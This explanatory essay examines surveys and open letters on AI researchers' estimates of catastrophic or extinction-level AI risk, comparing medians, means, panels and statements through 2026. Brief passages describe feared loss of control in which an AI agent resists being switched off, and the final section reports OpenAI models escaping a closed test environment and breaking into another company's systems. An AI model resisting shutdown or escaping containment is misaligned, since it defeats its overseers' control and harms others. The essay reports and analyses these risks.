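# Expert concern about catastrophic AI risk, and whether awareness of a problem means it is being addressed

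## Two questions about expert concern

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a real chance that the technology will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. In a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate of that probability was 5% in 2023 and 10% in a later round, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Some people find this reassuring because they assume that specialists who talk about a danger have studied it and have it under control. Others reply that a profession can talk about a danger for decades and still do too little about it.

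This exchange mixes two questions. The first is whether AI researchers agree that AI could be catastrophic. Surveys and signed statements bear directly on that. The second is whether researchers' awareness of the danger means somebody is dealing with it. Opinion polls can't settle that, because the answer depends on what laboratories, governments and researchers have done.

Both disputes can distract from whether the experts are right. Near-unanimous worry would not make a danger real, and a company could spend billions guarding against something that was never going to happen. The questions also overlap. Commenters on the political writer Richard Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* point out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low risk estimates would then depend on a response that nobody has made yet,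 so it would be circular to cite those estimates as a reason not to respond.

### The inference from awareness to action

Written out as an argument, the reassuring thought has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts in the field know of the problem.
2. What experts know of, they analyse.
3. What they analyse, they manage.
4. So experts are managing the problem.

Call this the inference from awareness to action. It is logically valid: anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so a critic has to say which premise fails. And it often works. The physicist Max Tegmark, defending the study of AI dangers against the charge of alarmism in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, brought up the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought carefully through everything that could go wrong with a crewed flight to the moon. He credits that thinking with the programme's success. (Apollo's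 leaders could also redesign the rocket or hold the launch. A researcher who answers a survey about AI usually has no such power.)

The strength of the argument depends on what "manage" means. Risk managers define a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence, and they recognise four standard responses: tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) conclude that, for AI, "the analysis and recognition of a risk can be coupled with non-action". A company could accept that AI might cause human extinction, decide to tolerate the risk for now, and still have managed it in the loose sense. If "manage" covers all four responses, premise 3 is fairly safe, but the conclusion offers little comfort. If "manage" means adequate action, which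 brings the risk down to an acceptable level before the harm would occur, the conclusion is very comforting, but premise 3 needs evidence.

There are five stages between knowing about a problem and solving it. A leaking roof on a block of flats illustrates them.

1. Awareness. The tenant on the top floor sees a brown stain on her ceiling and tells the other owners.
2. Analysis. Someone has to find the hole. Water runs along beams, so the hole may be several metres from the stain, and the whole building can know about the leak for a year without knowing where the rain gets in.
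3. Resources. A roofer costs money, and the owners on the ground floor, whose ceilings are dry, can vote against paying.
4. A remedy that works. The roofer seals the gap around the chimney, and at the next storm the stain grows anyway because the cracked tiles were the trouble.
5. Adoption in time. The owners agree on new tiles and pay for them, but the scaffolding can't go up until April and the beams rot in February.

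If any one stage fails, the rain still comes in. Suppose that awareness is certain and that each of the four later stages has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Those odds are generous, but all four stages would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The figures are invented, and for some problems every stage is close to certain. But the owners could discuss the roof every evening in any of these cases, so an outsider can learn very little from the amount of discussion about how likely the roof is to be fixed.

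The complaints of people who worry about AI have moved through these stages over the years. When Tegmark was setting up the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such dangers, he wrote an op-ed with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, lists it as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, the op-ed concluded with dismay that experts were not taking the threat of runaway AI seriously. That was a complaint about awareness, or close to one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, grants that many people, including decision-makers, now know that AI might pose catastrophic risks. He fears a catastrophe "that many knew was possible, but whose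 prevention wasn't prioritized enough".

The newer complaints concern the later stages. On resources, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an argument by Matheny that extinction risks are market failures, because nobody who pays to reduce one gets a noticeable benefit, and that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. On remedies, Bengio says nobody yet knows how to make an AI system smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. On adoption, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These claims come from people who want more action, so they need to be checked against the record. But they show that someone can accept premise 1 in full, and even be one of the experts it refers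 to, and still reject the conclusion.

### What people fear, and on what scale

The feared outcomes fall roughly into three groups. The first is loss of control, in which companies give more and more work to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), and a very capable agent pursues its goal by means its owners never wanted, perhaps resisting attempts to switch it off. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to make weapons. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, named new biological viruses and devastating cyberattacks among the possible harms, though he was describing what an AI might do by itself. The third is conflict that AI drives or worsens. Bengio mentions the fear that AI could supply weapons for a first strike, a fear that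 pushes rival states to hurry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on large-scale AI risks, said that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war.

"Catastrophic" has no fixed threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, gives more than one million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of harm on that scale within five years if present trends continue. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) cites a forecast of less than 0.5% for AI killing about a billion people by 2030. The forecast comes from a Forecasting Research Institute dashboard that collects predictions by AI models,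 described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The two figures are less at odds than they look, because a billion deaths is a thousand times a million, and a large enough financial crash would meet the experts' threshold without killing anyone.

Extinction-level risk covers both human extinction and disempowerment, meaning a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, in which people might survive. The surveys of conference authors ask about both together, but people who cite the results tend to leave out disempowerment. On a programme by the Washington State broadcaster TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues against building superhuman AI by present methods, gave the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although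 the question also covered disempowerment. The popular term P(doom), for a person's own probability of such an outcome, makes this omission easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who is speaking.

### Who counts as an expert

In this debate, who counts as an expert depends on the survey or statement. The largest surveys count people who published at major AI conferences or in a leading journal. Portfolio repeats the surveyors' own warning that this probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, since those companies publish less than they used to. Other studies consult AI safety specialists, who work on preventing serious harm from AI. These specialists know the arguments best, but they are also "a small world", in the words of Mother Jones' *The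 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and other people hotly contest many of their premises. Mixed panels add people from policy, economics or forecasting.

The answer depends on who is asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas worried least. This could be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Such self-selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put a slightly reworded version of the conference authors' question to the audience of a Harvard event, who had chosen to attend, the median answer fell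 between 40% and 60%.

Knowing how to build a system is also a different skill from forecasting its effects. An engineer who trains AI models can say from experience whether current methods control them reliably. But the amount of harm also depends on what companies release, what governments allow and what attackers try, and training models teaches engineers little about those. AI researchers have misjudged the pace of technical progress too. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT most of them, himself included, expected such abilities to be decades away. Some forecasters did better on technical progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and judged that the technical ones had held up while the political and cultural ones mostly had not. That is one forecaster's record, but it suggests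 that people who predict AI's technical progress correctly may still be wrong about politics and culture.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies prediction, tested experts' accuracy by having them name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting to see what happened. Harford observes that this method doesn't work well when the event is human extinction. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that such probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" because no validated model produces them. Bengio would trust the survey figures to some extent, much as one trusts economists' long-range predictions in aggregate, but he agrees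 that they can't drive policy alone. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about how much weight a probability deserves on its own, and disagree mainly about the arguments behind it.

### Median, mean and consensus

Even with the group and the question settled, one set of answers can yield two headlines. Suppose that ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause an extinction-level outcome:

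0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%.

The median is the middle of the ordered list. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, which is 162 divided by 10, or 16.2%. It would be accurate to report that these ten researchers see a 5% risk or that they see a 16% risk.

The gap comes from the two highest answers, which account for 118 of the 162 points. If the most worried researcher moved from 78% to 98%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay the same. Low answers can't pull the mean down as far, because a probability can't go below zero.

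Neither figure is wrong. The median is the middle answer, with as many answers above as below. The mean gives every researcher's answer equal weight, which makes it the more natural figure for someone who has to act on the group's opinion and doesn't know which member to believe. But a few extreme answers, including careless ones, can change the mean a lot. The invented list copies the median and mean that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports from 1,321 respondents. Bengio cites that survey's 5% median, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4%, from a version of the question with a 100-year limit.

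A consensus is agreement by a large majority of a defined group on a stated proposition. Nine of the ten invented researchers put the risk above zero, so they have a consensus that it exists, but not that it is 10% or more, since only four put it that high. You can't tell either fact from the median alone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, answered the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably echo published polls, so their agreement is weak evidence about the danger. The conference authors surveyed in December 2024 also had a median of 10%, but by the quartiles that Hanania quotes, a quarter of them answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more.

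## What surveys of AI researchers report

Most of the figures people quote for AI researchers' views on extinction come from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 in the title responded to the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026. In studies by other groups, median estimates for disasters on a global scale range from less than 0.1% to 25%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group asked and whom it asked.

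### How the Expert Survey works

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from a fixed list of publications, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In the first two rounds, the list covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, the surveyors added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% responded. They paid respondents about $50 for roughly 15 minutes' work. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's feelings about extinction would not affect whether they took part.

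The surveyors give each respondent only part of the questionnaire, randomly assigning one of many paths through it, which lets them ask more questions without making the survey longer for anyone. Grace, who has led all four rounds, complains in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that this design has misled readers. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within a hundred years because the rest received one of two very similar questions, but some readers concluded that the rest had skipped it.

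In 2023, surveyors asked each respondent to assume that somebody will one day build high-level machine intelligence, which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad.

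Later, each person got one of three direct questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the surveyors varied the cause and the deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for 2023:

| What respondents judged | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that somebody builds it | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
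| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. The share was lowest for the question in the top row and highest for the direct questions.

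The medians are close together but not fully consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader question. The questions were randomly assigned, and the same pattern had appeared in 2022, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a particular mechanism may have made the outcome easier to picture.

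The means are similarly puzzling. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%, then a few minutes later gave extinction or disempowerment an average of between 14% and 19%. In the earlier question, they had to assume that someone builds high-level machine intelligence, which should have raised their answers if it had any effect. Perhaps having to make the probabilities add up to 100% reminded people of the good outcomes, or perhaps some counted disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad. The hundred-year limit barely changed the answers, so either respondents think most of the danger falls within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

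### Optimists who fear extinction

Many AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were optimistic on balance but still saw some risk of catastrophe. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, which amounts to about a third of all respondents. In total, 58% of respondents put the chance that high, so net optimists made up more than half of that group.

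Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The same answers could therefore support a headline that half of AI researchers fear extinction or one that two-thirds of them are optimistic.

Most of them also thought something other than extinction deserved the most concern. AI Impacts asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Portfolio reports similar figures from the fourth round, in which 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These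 answers are hard to compare with the extinction estimates because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being terrible, and respondents didn't have to say which they meant.

Respondents agreed most clearly about AI safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, and in the fourth round 72% wanted more of it. But AI Impacts defines such research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Its examples range from work on long-term existential risks to policy research on how the public can benefit from AI, so a researcher could want more safety research without being concerned about extinction.

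The surveyors also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Getting an AI system to pursue what people really want is known as the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% of those asked called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

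AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns, and respondents may have had the general public in mind. Still, the result is relevant to anyone who cites the 5% median as the profession's endorsement of public fears.

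### Four rounds, from 2016 to 2024

The published comparisons include the direct questions only from 2022 onward. For 2016, the comparison uses the question about extremely bad outcomes. According to Grace, the median answer to that question was the same in 2016 as in 2023. The 5% figure therefore predates ChatGPT by six years, so the recent boom in public attention can't have created it.

In 2022, the median answer to the broad direct question was 5% and the mean was 15.7%. For the question about control, the median was 10% and the mean was 20.5%. Only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second, so it was worth running the much larger 2023 round, which produced nearly the same figures.

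On the question about extremely bad outcomes, respondents were a little less worried in 2023 than in 2022, even though they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The mean probability they gave fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

For the fourth round, the surveyors sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% responded. After removing people invited by mistake, the surveyors analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. On the broad direct question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the three direct questions together, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved again, to 2042.

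The median can double without a big change in opinion, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People who guess at probabilities like round numbers, and presumably few of them choose 7% or 8%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half the group answers 10% or more, and then jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 50% answered 10% or more to the broad question. (The surveyors give 41% as the lowest share for any of the direct questions, and with a median of 5% the share can't have been much above half.) If the share for the broad question in the fourth round was close to the combined 51%, a shift of about one researcher in ten, or fewer, would have been enough to double the median.

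Opinion about the right pace of development also shifted slightly. AI Impacts asked which speed of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose faster than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 35% slower. In the fourth round, 34% chose faster, 29% current and 34% slower, and the share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. What researchers want done can't be inferred from their estimates of the danger, since half of them gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance but only a third wanted to slow down.

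### Who answered

A response rate of 10% or 15% raises concern about non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Researchers who are very worried about AI might be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future.

Grace replies that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey reached the last page, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Even if everyone who left or skipped the question was among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. Grace also points out that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample could include.

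Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject and had discussed it a few times at most. Their median was also 5%. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, so activists can't have produced the headline figure by responding in large numbers.

She also found that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so a perfectly balanced sample might be more worried about those outcomes. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

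Grace is defending her own survey, and no check on the people who answered can establish what the other 85% think. But the check on respondents who had barely considered the subject does answer the objection that worried people produced the median. It also means that some of the answers behind the 5% median are first guesses from people who said they could hardly remember thinking about the question. Their answers count the same as those of people who have studied the arguments for years.

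### Panels that asked something else

Other groups have tried to get more considered answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, give their reasons, read one another's and can then revise their answers. Its 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025, rating the severity of 24 kinds of risk on a five-point scale. The top level, "catastrophic", could mean the million deaths or $100 billion in losses already mentioned, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

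The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, assuming business as usual, in which governments and organisations carry on with what they already do and add no further safeguards against AI. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, with an average estimate of 21.5%. These capabilities, such as skill at deception, hacking or designing weapons, might do harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. The average estimate for competition between developers or states that rush out unsafe systems was 16.6%.

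The experts then made the same judgement for a world with pragmatic mitigations. Only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. All 24 stayed above 5%. The experts therefore estimated that practical measures, which the world was not yet taking when they answered, would bring 13 of the 18 risks that had been above 10% below that level. Nobody has tested this estimate, but it suggests that these experts don't regard the risks as already under control.

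They also had views about who should act. The researchers defined responsibility by who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts gave most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged ordinary users and the public to be the most vulnerable. Anyone who takes comfort from the fact that experts have studied these risks should notice that the experts, having studied them, mostly passed the job to companies and governments. (Some of the panellists may work for such organisations.)

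The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

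The median expert gave these chances of such a catastrophe:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' median risk by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one (10% versus 2%), and the risk by 2030 is about twelve times higher. An overall estimate depends on how likely you think each world is. Someone who gave the rapid world a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, and ignored everything in between, would get 4.4% by 2100 (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). The 30% is only an example, but it shows how much of a disagreement about catastrophe can come from a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

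In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

Optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some of those who doubted that deaths would reach 10% of humanity expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules. As Hanania's commenters suspected, some low estimates already include a response that hasn't happened yet. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system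 on safety grounds by 2030.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The institute asked about an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, higher than the median expert's 62% and twice the 35% given by the median member of the public. The forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

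Among the groups surveyed, people who work on these dangers professionally give the highest estimates. In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk answered a questionnaire before attending a summit, and 59 of them agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Self-selection probably explains part of why these estimates are so high, since someone who had studied the danger and put it at one in a thousand would probably have chosen to work on something else.

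The most recent poll is one of the smallest. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. About 30% found it highly plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. With so few respondents, chance alone could easily shift each figure by eight or ten percentage points, but the mix of hope and alarm looks much like what AI Impacts found in a sample 27 times as large.

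### Which figures can be compared

The table below sets out the main results. A dash means that the figure isn't among the published results used here.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2016 | 352 conference authors in all | Extremely bad long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | – |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2022 | 149 of 738 conference authors | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 15.7% |
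| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 authors (15% response) | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | December 2024 | Part of a sample of 1,580 authors (10% response) | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
| Delphi study | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, under business as usual | – | 21.5% |
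| Survey of summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

The safest comparison is between rounds of the Expert Survey, because almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those in earlier rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The list of venues grew in 2023, and different people answer each time, so a shift of a point or two means little. Conference authors' concern about extinction appears to have stayed roughly the same since 2022 and may have risen somewhat in the last round.

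The closest comparison between the conference authors and the safety leaders uses the 2023 question with the hundred-year limit, since the leaders judged much the same outcome over a slightly shorter period. The authors' median was 5% and the leaders' was 25%. The two eventful years between the surveys could explain some of that gap, though the authors' own answers changed by much less between 2023 and the end of 2024.

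The conference authors' 10% and the forecasting panel's 2% are estimates of different outcomes, so they don't show that the conference authors are five times as worried. If an AI-designed virus killed a billion people within five years and humanity then recovered, the panel would count that as a catastrophe but AI Impacts would not. AI systems taking permanent control of the world while keeping everyone alive would count only for AI Impacts. One person could therefore give both estimates without contradicting herself. Definitions also matter for an older forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, a figure that excludes disempowerment without extinction.

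Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That figure reflects researchers' priorities and doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still name deepfakes as their main concern because deepfakes already exist.

The Delphi estimates for the 24 risks cannot be added up to get a total, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

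The Delphi study and the forecasting panel each include an estimate similar enough to compare. Both use $100 billion of damage as a threshold, but the alternative threshold is 50 deaths for the panel and more than a million for the Delphi study. The panel's experts gave their smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031, the second figure apparently assuming that it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Over nearly the same period, the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to a disaster with a much higher death threshold, from dangerous capabilities alone. The panel's figure is built from medians and the Delphi figure is a mean, and the Delphi experts could count intangible harms that the panel could not. Even allowing for these differences, the two groups probably disagree about the next five years.

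## Public warnings signed or made by AI researchers

Since March 2023, AI researchers have signed four prominent statements about advanced AI and its dangers. In September 2026, several well-known researchers also gave their own warnings, some of which included a probability. Unlike a survey, which also invites answers from people who see no danger, an open letter carries only the names of people who agree with it.

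### Two statements in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if laboratories couldn't arrange the pause quickly. While other AI research continued, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

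The signers asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda or automate away all the jobs, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Someone who cared about only one of these dangers could sign. The signers also wrote that AI needed careful planning and management, and that this level of planning "is not happening". They wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent reviews before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them.

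The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reports that Elon Musk signed the letter, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio did too. A week after the letter was published, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures, but it invites anyone who visits its website to add one. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported at the time that some supposed signers denied any involvement.

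Two months later, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed too. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, the signers included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta". The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

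The signers committed themselves to very little, because a "global priority" could mean more research grants, a new regulator or a treaty. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, called for guardrails and institutions and pointed to international cooperation over nuclear weapons, but people could sign the statement without agreeing with the press release. The center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

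### From a ban to the means of slowing down

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI able to outsmart humans, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The full text appears in the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. One signer, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause.

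The consensus condition puts the burden of proof on developers, because the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. That agreement seems far off, since about half of the conference authors who answer AI Impacts' direct questions put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

More than 700 people had signed by the day of release, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 134,000. The signers included Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon as well as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, so the total doesn't show what AI researchers think. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentioned signers who did research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and named two AI company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It didn't name Altman, Hassabis or Amodei,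 and it probably would have if they had signed.

Employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. They wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every company did so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

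A copy of the list made on the day of the launch has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Two days later the total had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signers include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Meta had been missing in May 2023, but this time its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The day after the launch, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that only Musk's company xAI was conspicuously missing.

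Outside campaigners had wanted a slowdown since March 2023, but what people at the AI companies were willing to sign changed. In May 2023 the companies' leaders agreed that there was a danger, and in July 2026 many of their staff added that the world had no way to slow AI development and that governments should help build one.

Nolan links the timing to a security breach that month, in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach rattled even Altman, a leading advocate of faster progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

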